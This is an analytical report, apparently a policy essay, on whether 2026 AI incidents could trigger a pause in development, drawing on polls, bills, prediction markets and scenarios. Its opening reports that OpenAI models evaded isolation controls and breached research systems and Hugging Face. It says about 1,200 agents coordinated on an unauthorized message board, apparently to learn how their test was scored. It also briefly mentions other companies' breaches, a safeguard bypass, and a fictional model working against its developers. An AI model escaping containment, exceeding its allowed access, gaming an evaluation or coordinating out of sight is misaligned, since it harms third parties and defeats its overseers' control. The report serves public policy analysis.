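In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards reduced. The models got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and into Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). An unreleased research model was mainly responsible. Hugging Face reported an intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI (2026) disclosed five days later that its models were behind it. The research group METR found that about 1,200 AI agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

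On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. Meta and Google have disclosed similar cases.

Investigators found no sign that OpenAI's models meant to do damage. A Hugging Face employee who helped investigate told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Fortune reported that the models were looking for answers to their test, but METR later concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

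The cause of the breach matters for policy because isolating tests better could fix weak security but not a problem with alignment, meaning how well a model's goals match what its developer intends. OpenAI blamed both, and said the behavior had emerged in its research environment more than two months before the breach, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs in that time.

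METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis of the incident, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only July 7 to 13, according to Fortune (2026). Outsiders have therefore checked OpenAI's account of the attack more thoroughly than its account of the missed warnings.

### Whether public opinion changed

Several pollsters asked Americans about the pace of AI in 2026. The last column leaves out people who were unsure or didn't answer.

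| Pollster and dates | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Too fast, among those who chose an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, February 17–23 | 63% | 19% | 2% | 75% |
| YouGov, May 9–11 | 71% | 27% | 2% | 71% |
| YouGov, May 29–June 1 | 65% | 22% | 1% | 74% |
| YouGov, July 25–27 | 63% | 24% | 2% | 71% |
| AP-NORC, September 24–28 | 64% | 27% | 8% | 65% |

The February figures come from Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). The answers in YouGov's early May poll (2026) add up to 100%, so respondents apparently couldn't say they were unsure. That probably explains why "too fast" seemed to fall six points by June.

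The best comparison is between YouGov's polls before and after OpenAI's disclosure on July 21. The share who said AI was advancing too quickly went from 65% to 63% in YouGov's late July poll (2026), which had a margin of error of 3.3 points. If the earlier poll had a similar margin, the margin on the change is about 4.7 points, so the true change could be from a fall of about seven points to a rise of about three. The disclosure therefore caused no large jump in that share in its first week, though many people may not have heard about it by then.

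Later polls show little movement either. In a late-September Quinnipiac University Poll, 53% said AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 55% in March. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which the share who thought AI was harming society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since March, though sampling error could explain the change. But YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll from September 18 to 21, points to a faster shift that month.

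Party differences may have changed more than the overall level of concern. In YouGov's polls, the gap between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who thought AI was advancing too quickly grew from five points to 12, mostly because the Republican share fell from 66% to 56%. The samples for each party are small, but the long-term trend is similar. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that the share of liberals with this worry rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely changed. A slowdown law needs Republican votes, so a warning that mainly alarms Democrats does little to help one pass.

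By September, pollsters were also asking directly whether AI development should stop. In Quinnipiac's poll, 30% wanted US companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. This is compatible with CBS's finding that very few people wanted AI stopped completely, because Quinnipiac's option was temporary. In a mid-September survey for Politico, 48% favored a pause and 31% wanted development to continue, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026).

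These results are evidence that people support a pause, but not that the incidents caused that support. In 2023, 72% of voters already wanted to slow AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. Interviewing the same people before and after an incident would be a better test. The Annenberg Public Policy Center could do this with its panel, because it finished a round of interviews on July 19, two days before OpenAI's disclosure (*AI W38 Topline*, 2026).

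### What Congress, regulators and companies did

Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in some emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Defying an emergency order could cost a company $20 million a day.

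But the bill might not have applied to the breach that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. The July breach began in an internal test of an unreleased model.

| Response | Date | Connection to the July breach | Legal force by early December |
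|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | July 23 | Came two days after OpenAI's disclosure | None; still in committee on November 26 |
| FRONTIER Act | July | Grew out of a draft from June 4 | None; Trahan was still revising it |
| OpenAI's pauses | August to October | Followed the breach and a smaller incident in September | Voluntary |
| Senator Hawley's inquiry into OpenAI | September | Concerns the breach | None by itself |
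| Federal Trade Commission investigation | Confirmed September 30 | Began before OpenAI's disclosure | Could lead to enforcement |
| White House accord | September 29 | Followed the incidents and the companies' own warnings | Voluntary |

Axios reported both Hawley's inquiry and the earlier start of the Federal Trade Commission's investigation, which covers several AI companies.

Congress was most active on AI in mid-September, nearly two months after OpenAI's disclosure. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) dates several new bipartisan efforts to the week after current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that AI could threaten humanity's existence. But Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal also cited the breach when they asked for a vote on a bill they had introduced a year earlier, writing that "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed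 any lingering doubts about the danger.

They did not get one before the election. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, counted three AI bills in the Senate, none with a timetable for a vote. On September 16, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, described the window to act before the midterms as "essentially shut".

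In November, House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Lau and colleagues report that the group plans to quickly assess the causes of AI malfunctions and advise Congress. It has no power to stop a company, but it could help members respond faster to the next incident. In late November, Obernolte still hoped the House would pass his AI bill before the new Congress began, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti.

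### What else could explain the response

Concern about AI was growing before July for other reasons. Blue Rose Research (2026), a polling firm, found in January that AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues in importance to Americans but had risen more than any other issue over the previous year. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that fear of losing jobs to AI was rising by March. Gallup (2026) found that Americans' views of AI had become less favorable after two years of improvement, with young adults' views changing the most.

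The election campaign and the fight over data centers also complicate the comparison. A candidate who promised in October to regulate AI may have been responding to the breach, to electricity bills or to an opponent's advertising. The September warnings from company employees and executives are another possible cause, though the incidents may have prompted some of those warnings.

Researchers could partly separate these causes by comparing two kinds of worry. If *R* is the share of people worried about AI acting on its own and *J* is the share worried about losing jobs to AI, a rough estimate of the incidents' effect is

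(*R* after − *R* before) − (*J* after − *J* before)

For example, if *R* rose ten points while *J* rose six, the estimate would be four points. This assumes that both worries would have grown by the same amount without the incidents, and that the incidents did not affect worries about jobs.

The clearest effects of the breach are therefore OpenAI's security measures, Hawley's inquiry and the timing of the Kill Switch Act. The bill itself was probably being drafted before OpenAI's disclosure, since two days is very little time to write one.

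### Comparing possible triggers

Different events would put pressure on people with different powers. The assessments in this table are judgments based on the events of 2026 and how each form of slowdown works.

| Possible trigger | Would the cause be clear? | Whom would it mobilize? | Most likely form of slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-casualty or very costly accident | Often not at first | Victims, the wider public and both parties | Release restriction within days, perhaps a law later |
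| Demonstrated loss of control | Fairly clear if the developer shares its records | Researchers, company staff and security officials | Company pause, then possibly a training halt or an agreement with China |
| Near miss | Clear to specialists, easy for others to dismiss | People who already follow AI | Company pause and safety rules |
| Sudden employment shock | Disputed | Workers, unions and local politicians | Workplace rules that slow AI indirectly |
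| Official finding of a dangerous capability | Clear if officials set the test in advance | Officials, and few members of the public | Release restriction |

An incident with many victims would create the most pressure for a pause, but people might not blame the model's developer. If a hacker used a model to cause a long blackout, politicians could blame the hacker, the power company's security or the developer. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to cause harm, while 33% were more concerned about AI agents acting on their own. An incident in which someone misused AI might lead to stricter limits on who can use powerful models, but no new limits on training.

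A loss of control would make the strongest case for halting training, because a model can escape before anyone releases it. The July breach was a limited example. OpenAI could contain its models once it knew what they were doing, and skeptics could say the models hacked because their test called for it. A model that kept operating despite its developer's efforts to shut it down would be much harder to dismiss. It would also threaten China as much as the United States, which could make a joint halt easier to negotiate. But a US president would still lack clear legal authority to stop training across the industry.

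Near misses are the only kind of event in the table for which 2026 provides good evidence. They led to company pauses and a lot of legislative activity, but no government order to stop training.

A sudden rise in unemployment would affect people who pay little attention to hacking. In AP-NORC's poll, most members of both parties thought it important for the government to protect workers. But concern doesn't always lead to action. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who fears that AI will take his job, said there was nothing he could do to control the technology, according to the Los Angeles Times. The earlier evidence on unions suggests that workers who do organize would probably demand job protections before demanding a halt to AI training.

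An official finding does not require victims or much public attention. The best example is the Commerce Department's June order against two Anthropic models, prompted by a bypass of one model's safeguards. The July breach led to no comparable order, and early evidence about Astra's hacking abilities contributed to only a temporary pause at OpenAI.

A finding of danger is most likely to force a pause if a law already specifies what must happen next. Otherwise, officials can decide that the danger is manageable, and companies can rewrite their own thresholds. The public might accept such a law, since 86% of Quinnipiac's respondents supported mandatory independent safety standards even if the standards slowed AI down.

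### Whether warnings lead to action

Skeptics have good reason to doubt that another warning would lead to a pause, because people often disagree about what an incident means. After the September warnings, Trump dismissed the danger and said the government already had "tremendous" power over AI companies, according to Roll Call. Someone who accepts that view can treat any breach as a reason to enforce existing laws rather than to pause development.

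Investigators can narrow these disagreements, and OpenAI's admission that both alignment and security had failed makes it harder to blame security alone. Governments also sometimes act before they have a complete explanation, as they did when they grounded the Boeing 737 MAX.

A quick technical fix can also remove the pressure to act. The Commerce Department lifted its June order once Anthropic had a filter against the bypass, and OpenAI's September halt ended in less than two weeks. But fixing one weakness doesn't prevent the next incident. OpenAI strengthened its security in August and still had an incident in September. If failures like this continue, claims that the problem is solved will become less convincing.

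People may also get used to incidents that don't affect them. The nearly flat polls fit this explanation, but they would also fit a public that was already too worried to become much more so. OpenAI, at least, did not become less cautious, since it halted more kinds of work after the September incident than after the larger one in August.

Competition with China is the strongest reason for doubt. A government that has just seen what AI agents can do to computer systems may want better agents of its own. House Speaker Mike Johnson has already cited competition with China in arguing against a moratorium. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% thought it was more important to develop AI safely than to stay ahead of the rest of the world, but neither Johnson nor Trump adopted that position. Trump's November promise of "joint guardrails" with China included no limit on training.

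Solender offers a more hopeful precedent, noting that Congress now passes major bipartisan laws most often after crises. After the Covid-19 pandemic and the January 6 attack on the Capitol, it passed large bills on infrastructure and computer chips, as well as a gun safety law. The comparison is only partly encouraging, because the infrastructure and chip laws mostly gave out money, and restricting a rich industry is harder.

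Even if any single event is unlikely to lead to a pause, a series of them might. Suppose an event has to overcome all four obstacles (disputed blame, a quick fix, public indifference and fear of China) and has a 60% chance of overcoming each. The chance that one event leads to a pause is then

0.6⁴ ≈ 13%

With five such events, the chance that at least one leads to a pause is

1 − (1 − 0.13)⁵ ≈ 50%

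These inputs are invented, and the calculation treats each obstacle and each event as independent. The true chance will be lower if people get used to warnings and react less to later events, and higher if repeated failures convince them that companies can't control their models.

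## Forecasts from markets, expert panels and scenario exercises

In June 2026, forecasters on Metaculus, a website that combines people's predictions, gave a 9% chance that the United States and China would agree to limit frontier AI development before 2029. Traders on the betting exchange Kalshi gave a 10% to 13% chance that a leading developer would pause some of its work for safety reasons before 2027. A panel of AI experts gave even odds that a major government would restrict a model's release by 2030.

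The forecasts differ partly because they cover different events. All three also predate the July breach of Hugging Face, the September calls for a slowdown and Trump's promise of "joint guardrails", so they are better evidence of what people expected beforehand than of the chances in December. At least one skeptic had begun to reconsider by July. Faster, Please!'s *Yes, fear of self-improving AI might actually lead to a slowdown* suggested that prediction market prices could be a sign of a coming slowdown, although its author favors faster progress and had long doubted that governments would do much to delay it.

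### How a price becomes a probability

On an exchange such as Kalshi, a "yes" contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. People conventionally read a price of 60 cents as a 60% chance, according to HR NEWS's *Betting on the Ballot* (2026). Someone who believes the chance is 70% expects to make ten cents by buying at 60, which pushes the price up. Someone who believes it is 50% expects to gain by betting on "no", which pushes the price down. The price therefore reflects the beliefs of everyone who trades, with more weight on those who risk more money.

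Manifold uses play money, and Metaculus combines its users' estimates without betting. Forecasters on both sites compete mainly for reputation, so they lose little by being wrong, but they also don't have to tie up savings in a bet.

A market's price is less informative when few people trade. By June 3, 2026, Kalshi's market on company pauses had only $5,019 in trades, including $4 from the previous day, according to ClearMarket's *Will any major AI company pause research for safety reasons before 2027?* (2026). One person with a few hundred dollars could probably have moved the price by several points. By comparison, the typical Kalshi or Polymarket market on a policy question had about $30,000 in trades by late 2025, according to an analysis in the magazine Asterisk (2026).

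The same analysis found that markets with more trading were more accurate if they lasted at least 90 days, but not if they were shorter. Its author dismissed Kalshi's early Covid-19 markets, which averaged $8,000 in trades, as too small to be credible. In one, traders gave a 3% chance that German cases would pass a certain level, and a week later the Omicron variant pushed cases past it. He runs a company that provides AI forecasts, so he has a commercial reason to find fault with markets. But a market on AI pauses with $5,000 in trades is smaller than the average market he dismissed.

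Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons* lists Kalshi's rules for the market, which bar employees of the AI companies named in the contract and anyone with material nonpublic information from trading. This makes the market fairer, but it also keeps the people who know most about a coming pause from correcting the price.

Well-funded markets can be wrong too. The Daily Upside's *Midterms to Subject Prediction Markets to Reputational Stress Test* lists several favorites who lost in 2026, including a candidate for governor of Wisconsin whom traders had given a 95% chance of winning her primary. A few upsets are weak evidence of a problem, since one in 20 such favorites should lose. HR NEWS reports on a better test, in which the watchdog group Campaign for Accountability checked Kalshi's odds for 645 primaries and found that underdogs in competitive races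 won about 30% more often than their prices implied. If the same bias applied to AI pauses, a price of 10 cents would mean a 13% chance. But pauses are very different from primaries, and there are too few AI markets to check for the bias.

### Why distant events are hard to price

Long waits for settlement distort prices even when traders are well informed. *Prediction Markets Are Structurally Inaccurate When Forecasting Democratic Decline* (2026) points out that traders may not correct a wrong price because they would earn more from a savings account than from a contract that takes years to settle.

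Suppose a trader believes the chance of an event is *p*, and she could earn interest at a rate *r* elsewhere for the *T* years until the contract settles. Buying "yes" beats saving only if the price is below

*p* ÷ (1 + *r*)ᵀ

and buying "no" beats saving only if the price of "yes" is above

1 − (1 − *p*) ÷ (1 + *r*)ᵀ

Suppose a trader thinks the chance is 5% and can earn 4% a year on savings. If a contract paying $1 settles in seven months, she expects to earn more from savings than from trading at any price between 4.9 and 7.1 cents. If it settles in seven years, that range widens to between 3.8 and 27.8 cents. The seven-year contract could therefore trade at 25 cents even if every informed trader thought the chance was 5%.

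An exchange can reduce this problem by paying interest on the money traders have committed. The problem doesn't apply directly to Manifold or Metaculus, where no one gives up interest on real money. Forecasters there have a different reason to neglect distant questions, because many years will pass before anyone finds out who was right.

### Forecasts of a company pause

Several questions asked whether AI companies would pause voluntarily, but they defined a pause differently. Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing all* (2024) required a halt to all training runs above a certain size. Manifold's *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs* was copied from that question, with the added note that a pause of any length would count. Metaculus' *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* (2023) asked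 whether companies would jointly commit to limit their models' capabilities. Kalshi's market covered any pause in training or development for safety reasons.

| Question | Where | Date of forecast | Chance | Forecasters or money traded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company pauses all training above a certain size, before 2026 | Manifold | February 2025 | 4% | 59 traders |
| The same question | Manifold | May 2025 | 12% | Not given |
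| The same question | Metaculus | June 2025 | 2.5% | 85 forecasters |
| Three or more companies jointly commit to limit capabilities, before 2026 | Metaculus | June 2025 | 10% | 58 forecasters |
| A large technology company publicly pauses or limits AI development over safety, before 2027 | Manifold | May 2026 | 25% | 3 traders |
| xAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or OpenAI pauses any training or development for safety reasons, before 2027 | Kalshi, via ClearMarket | June 3, 2026 | 10% | $5,019 |
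| The same question | Kalshi, via Solflare | June 8, 2026 | 13% | Not given |

The first three rows show how much a forecast can depend on the site. Manifold's traders gave a 12% chance in May 2025, while Metaculus forecasters gave 2.5% for the same event a month later. Nothing obvious happened in between to explain the gap. The three-point rise in Kalshi's price over five days in June 2026 may also be meaningless, because that market has so little trading.

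### Whether OpenAI's August pause met Kalshi's terms

OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning, announced on August 18, is a good test of these definitions. Kalshi's *AIPAUSE*, the contract's official terms, covers a company that has "paused development or training on any model" for safety reasons. A pause in any other AI research also counts. The terms set no minimum length and don't require the company to stop all training, so it doesn't matter that OpenAI kept smaller runs going. The contract can settle before its final date if the event happens.

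On a plain reading, the contract should have paid out in August, and someone who bought "yes" at ten cents in June should have received a dollar. Kalshi could decide that a pause to improve cybersecurity was not a safety measure, although OpenAI had stopped partly because its own model might have dangerous hacking abilities. It could also rely on the shorter rules shown to traders, which name only *The New York Times* as the source for the outcome, while the full terms accept announcements from the companies. Kalshi's staff make the final decision, and their ruling on this market is unconfirmed. They could also consider OpenAI's wider halt in September and Anthropic's partial halts.

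The same pause would probably not have met the Metaculus criteria, even if the question had still been open, because OpenAI stopped one kind of training rather than every run above a given size. Its September halt came closer because it covered all training of the company's most capable models. Manifold's stricter definition for 2026 required a pause of at least a month involving frontier companies, and neither of OpenAI's halts lasted that long.

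The Kalshi contract could pay out if a company stopped a single experiment for an afternoon, so a price of 10% was a low estimate for an easy condition. A "yes" would be almost no evidence that frontier AI had slowed. One surprising outcome also does not prove the traders wrong, since events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten. Few people bet on the question, and those who did seem not to have expected a leading company to stop any of its training within three months.

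### Forecasts of a release restriction

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a regular panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records in forecasting competitions. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes the institute's ninth survey, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. Panelists forecast when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance of this happening by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. The median superforecaster also gave 50% by 2030.

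These figures imply that experts expected the annual chance to rise. If no government had acted by the end of 2028, the chance of a restriction in the next two years would be

(0.50 − 0.25) ÷ (1 − 0.25) ≈ 33%

or about 18% a year, compared with about 11% a year from the survey to the end of 2028. This treats "by 2028" as the end of that year.

The Commerce Department issued its order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 two days after the survey closed. The order did not count toward the survey question, which required a restriction on release, because Anthropic had already released both models. It affected the public much as a blocked release would have, but forecasters who had expected imminent government action got no credit for it.

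Cases since then have been ambiguous. The institute said it would watch whether government actions on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 met its criteria. In late June a second developer limited access to its new models at the government's request, but a company is legally free to refuse a request. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra would not count either, because no government ordered it.

In their written explanations, panelists who expected an early restriction cited Anthropic's earlier decision to withhold a Mythos model and the European Commission's new powers over releases, which took effect in August. Others thought that companies' voluntary restraint would make government orders unnecessary, and that governments usually regulate a technology's use after its release. The June order gives some support to both views, since the government acted quickly but only after the release.

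### Forecasts of legal limits on training

There is less good evidence on a training halt by law, because the available questions are either broader or about something different. The most relevant is Metaculus' *Will the United States place restrictions on compute capacity before 2050?* (2022). In December 2024, 101 forecasters gave a 41.9% chance, with a typical range of 22% to 60%. By June 4, 2026, after a year and a half of rapid AI progress, the forecast had barely changed, at 39.9% among 106 forecasters.

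A 40% chance by 2050, spread evenly over the years, is about 2% a year, or between 5% and 6% by the end of Trump's term in January 2029. The even spread is only for illustration. Trump could veto a new law, which makes one less likely before 2029, so a forecaster who agreed with the long-term figure should place most of the probability after that date.

A companion question, Metaculus' *Will the US place restrictions on the total compute capacity* (2023), covered limits on how much computing capacity individuals or companies may have, rather than limits on training. 80 forecasters gave such limits a 0.1% chance before 2026, and the question resolved "no". The Sanders-Casar bill might not count under that wording, because a company could obey a training threshold of 10²⁵ operations and still own as many chips as it liked.

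Other markets have similar problems. On June 3, 2026, Kalshi's traders gave a 17% chance that Congress would pass a law regulating AI by the end of the year, according to ClearMarket's *Will AI regulation become law by the end of 2026?* (2026). They had exchanged only $7,100 on the question. Many laws that would not delay a training run could count, so the chance of a halt in 2026 was presumably much lower. In December 2025, Manifold's traders gave a 17% chance that any developed country would limit the computation used in AI training "by 2026". The market's title doesn't make clear whether that meant the beginning or the end of the year.

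In June, 111 Metaculus forecasters also gave a 23% chance that the US government would take control of an AI company or project before 2029. Government control would make a halt easier to order, but officials might take control to speed up development. *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, by Anderson-Samways and Delaney, reports estimates from six professional forecasters and five policy experts of the chance that a government-led project would build the first AI system of a specified advanced level. Their average estimate was 34%, but their 90% confidence intervals were wide, averaging 11% to 61%. The experts also gave a higher estimate (40%) than the forecasters (28%).

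### Forecasts of an international agreement

In February 2025, a Manifold market gave a 5% chance that an international pause on large training runs would be in effect on January 1, 2028. Later questions cover dates further in the future and use different conditions.

Manifold's *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development* has the most demanding criteria. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. A "yes" resolution requires a binding or enforced moratorium with real means of enforcement, such as inspections or chip controls. The United States, China, the European Union and Britain must all join, unless some of them commit to enforcing the moratorium against the others. If it is unclear whether governments intend to enforce it, the market should resolve "no".

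Metaculus has asked whether the United States and China would sign a treaty that controls or monitors AI development (*Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development be*) and whether both would be party to one (*Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty*, 2024). Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* includes a later forecast on the second question.

| Event | Where | Date of forecast | Chance | Forecasters |
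|---|---|---|---|---|
| International pause on large training runs in effect on January 1, 2028 | Manifold | February 2025 | 5% | Not given |
| US and China sign a treaty that controls or monitors AI, by 2030 | Metaculus | January 2025 | 35% | 19 |
| US and China are party to such a treaty, by 2030 | Metaculus | July 2025 | 19% | Not given |
| The same event | Metaculus | August 2025 | 16% | 22 |
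| International moratorium on frontier AGI, before 2034 | Manifold | March 2026 | 23% | 9 |
| US and China agree to limit frontier AI development, before 2029 | Metaculus | June 2026 | 9% | 144 |

The change from "sign" to "be party to" may explain much of the drop from 35% to 19%. A president can sign a treaty quickly, but the United States becomes a party only after the Senate approves it and the president ratifies it. The two forecasts also came six months apart, and the first had only 19 forecasters, so some of the gap may have other causes. Either event could happen without a slowdown, because a treaty that only let the two countries monitor each other's training would count.

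The June 2026 forecast of 9% is the most useful of these because it is recent, is specifically about limits and has the most forecasters. It equals about 3.6% a year. At that rate the chance by the end of 2033 would be about 24%, almost the same as Manifold's 23%. The match may be a coincidence, since Manifold's terms are much stricter and only nine people had traded.

Nothing that Trump and Xi had announced by early December would satisfy the June question, because none of it limits development. A forecaster could reasonably raise the 9% because the two leaders are now talking about guardrails, or lower it because two summits produced no limit and less time remains.

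### Forecasts of data center moratoria

Data center moratoria had already happened by the end of 2026, so traders' main difficulty is judging whether a given halt counts. Struct's *AI data center moratorium passed before 2027?* shows a Polymarket contract on which 260 traders had exchanged $38,162, more than seven times the amount on Kalshi's company-pause contract in June. The contract pays if a bill halting approvals for new AI data centers or major expansions becomes law anywhere in the United States by December 31. A moratorium on all data centers would also count.

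The halts in New York and Texas probably don't qualify, because the governors imposed them by order instead of signing bills. A small county's ordinance might qualify if "anywhere" includes local government. The question could therefore resolve "no" even though data centers face restrictions, or "yes" because of an ordinance that has very little effect on the country's computing supply.

### From a trigger to a pause

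None of these forecasts gives the chance that a disaster would cause a government to stop frontier training. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel did estimate the chance of a disaster, which it defined as an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes at least $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of one by the end of 2050, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%.

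The institute then asked when such an event would happen, assuming it happens by 2050. Both experts and superforecasters gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2031 and a 50% chance that it would happen by 2035. The overall chance of a disaster by either year is the figure for that year multiplied by the chance of a disaster by 2050.

| | By 2031 | By 2035 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.62 × 0.25 ≈ 16% | 0.62 × 0.50 = 31% | 62% |
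| Superforecasters | 0.70 × 0.25 ≈ 18% | 0.70 × 0.50 = 35% | 70% |

These products are approximate because they combine the median answers to two questions, which may come from different panelists.

To get from a disaster to a pause, let *t* be the chance of the disaster, *g* the chance of a pause if it happens, and *b* the chance of a pause if it doesn't. The overall chance of a pause is

*t* × *g* + (1 − *t*) × *b*

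Here a pause means a US government order that stops frontier training across the industry for at least a month, at some time before the end of 2031. The experts' answers give *t* = 15.5%. The values of *g* and *b* below are assumptions chosen to cover a wide range.

| Chance of a pause if a disaster happens (*g*) | Overall chance if *b* is 2% | Overall chance if *b* is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 10% |
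| 30% | 6% | 13% |
| 60% | 11% | 18% |

Even if a disaster had a 60% chance of leading to a pause, it would add only about nine points to the total by 2031 (0.155 × 0.60), because a disaster is fairly unlikely by then. If every disaster led to a pause and *b* were 10%, the total would still be only 24%. Someone who thinks a pause is more likely than not by 2031 must expect a disaster sooner than these experts do, or think a government could act without one. By 2035 the possibility of a disaster adds about twice as much to the total, which reaches 20% with *g* at 60% and *b* at 2%.

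*g* is probably toward the lower end. The definition includes an accident with 50 deaths, fewer than died in either Boeing 737 MAX crash, and regulators kept the plane flying after the first. Panelists most often expected cyberattacks and errors in infrastructure systems, followed by accidents with military AI. A government might respond to any of these with rules for power companies, better cybersecurity or limits on weapons, without restricting AI training. An event late in 2031 would also leave no time for a pause before the deadline.

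Metaculus has one forecast that bears on *g*, though only for a far worse disaster. In August 2025, 34 forecasters gave a 78% chance that the policy response would be insufficient if AI killed more than a million people before 2050. An insufficient response could still include a pause, so *g* could be much higher than the remaining 22%.

### Why conditional forecasts are scarce

An estimate of *g* is a conditional forecast, meaning a forecast of one event assuming another happens. Markets seldom offer these. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* explains that an exchange has to refund everyone if the condition is never met, and that such questions attract fewer customers than sports betting.

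Metaculus has asked conditional questions on which forecasters don't bet money. In one pair, 12 forecasters estimated when AI systems would be able to develop AI software, with and without a US restriction on computing capacity before 2026. Their estimates were July 2028 with a restriction and April 2027 without one, a difference of about 15 months. The United States imposed no restriction, so Metaculus annulled the forecast that assumed one, and its accuracy can't be tested.

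Even a good conditional forecast doesn't show cause and effect. An AI disaster is more likely when models are advancing quickly and companies are careless. Those conditions may also make a government more likely to impose a pause even without a disaster, so the chance of a pause *given* a disaster could be higher than the disaster alone would make it. This doesn't affect the calculation above, which needs only the conditional chance, but it matters to an advocate who wants to know how much a single event would change a president's mind.

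AI forecasters could fill some of the gap. They now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, according to Astral Codex Ten, and anyone can ask them a conditional question without finding traders. However, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions in a Forecasting Research Institute test about a year ago. Experts think they are still worse than top human forecasters on such questions, but expect them to improve gradually.

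### What leads to a slowdown in scenarios

Scenario writers and game designers can explore in much more detail what happens after a trigger. The best-known scenario is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. In it, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, finds evidence that its newest model has been working against its developers' intentions. A whistleblower leaks the evidence, the public is furious, and a committee of company and government officials must decide whether to keep using the model.

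The scenario has two endings. In one, the committee carries on and AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, it restricts the model, brings in outside researchers and returns to an older model before building a safer one. OpenBrain is only about two months ahead of its Chinese rival, so the president uses the Defense Production Act to give it computing power from other American developers. The slowdown is therefore a short pause at one company, made possible by its competitors' resources. The authors wrote this ending second to show a more hopeful outcome and did not recommend it as a plan.

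In 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute ran a two-day workshop with about 20 professional forecasters and AI experts. The organizers gave participants four possible versions of 2030 and asked what might lead to each. One group had to explain a lasting pause. In its story, terrorists use an AI model in 2026 to hack politicians' email and cameras, then blackmail them with real and faked material. Several politicians resign or die before an international police investigation exposes the scheme.

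The United States then seeks a treaty against training runs above about 10²⁸ operations, 1,000 times the threshold in the Sanders-Casar bill. China resists at first but agrees in return for continued access to AI chips. The scenario's victims include the officials who would have to approve a pause, so they have an unusually personal reason to act.

The group correctly guessed that OpenAI would release GPT-5 in 2025, but its assumption that China would be at least five years behind, with no model as good as GPT-4, now looks wrong. In June 2026, 49 Metaculus forecasters expected the American lead at the start of 2027 to be only about two months on each of three measures of AI ability. With such a small lead, the United States would have much less power to set the terms, and many more people in Washington would object to stopping first.

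Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who founded the AI security company Gladstone AI, described a more violent trigger in an October 2026 interview with Shapira, *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*. They expect a deadly AI incident to make Trump and Xi negotiate directly. In their example, 93 million people lose power for a month and two million die. They doubt this would produce a treaty, because the Senate would have to approve it, and they warn that the technology to verify a Chinese halt with confidence doesn't yet exist. On this view, governments should develop verification and enforcement methods before the disaster, much as Senator Kefauver had a drug bill ready before the thalidomide scandal.

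*Intelligence Rising* is a role-playing exercise about AI development in which players run governments and AI companies, choosing what to research and whether to cooperate. In 2024, facilitators who had run 43 games over four years reported that players often raced each other at first and that sudden crises could change their course. Some players reached international agreements but then struggled to maintain them.

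RAND, an American research organization, has run crisis games in which players act as senior US security officials during an AI-driven attack. Early on, they must work out whether a hostile government, criminals or the AI itself is responsible. Their answer affects whether they threaten another country, hunt for hackers or try to shut down a model, so uncertainty about who is responsible can delay a pause even when everyone agrees the emergency is serious.

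### Why a scenario is not a probability

A detailed story can feel more convincing than a vague one, but every added detail makes it less likely. The workshop's story needs at least six things to happen: the attack, its exposure, an American push for a treaty, Chinese consent, working technology to track chips, and enforcement across the supply chain. If each had a 70% chance once the earlier steps had happened, the whole sequence would have a chance of

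0.7⁶ ≈ 12%

That figure covers only this route to a pause, and there are many others. Estimating the total chance of a pause would require estimating the chance of every route, including those nobody has imagined.

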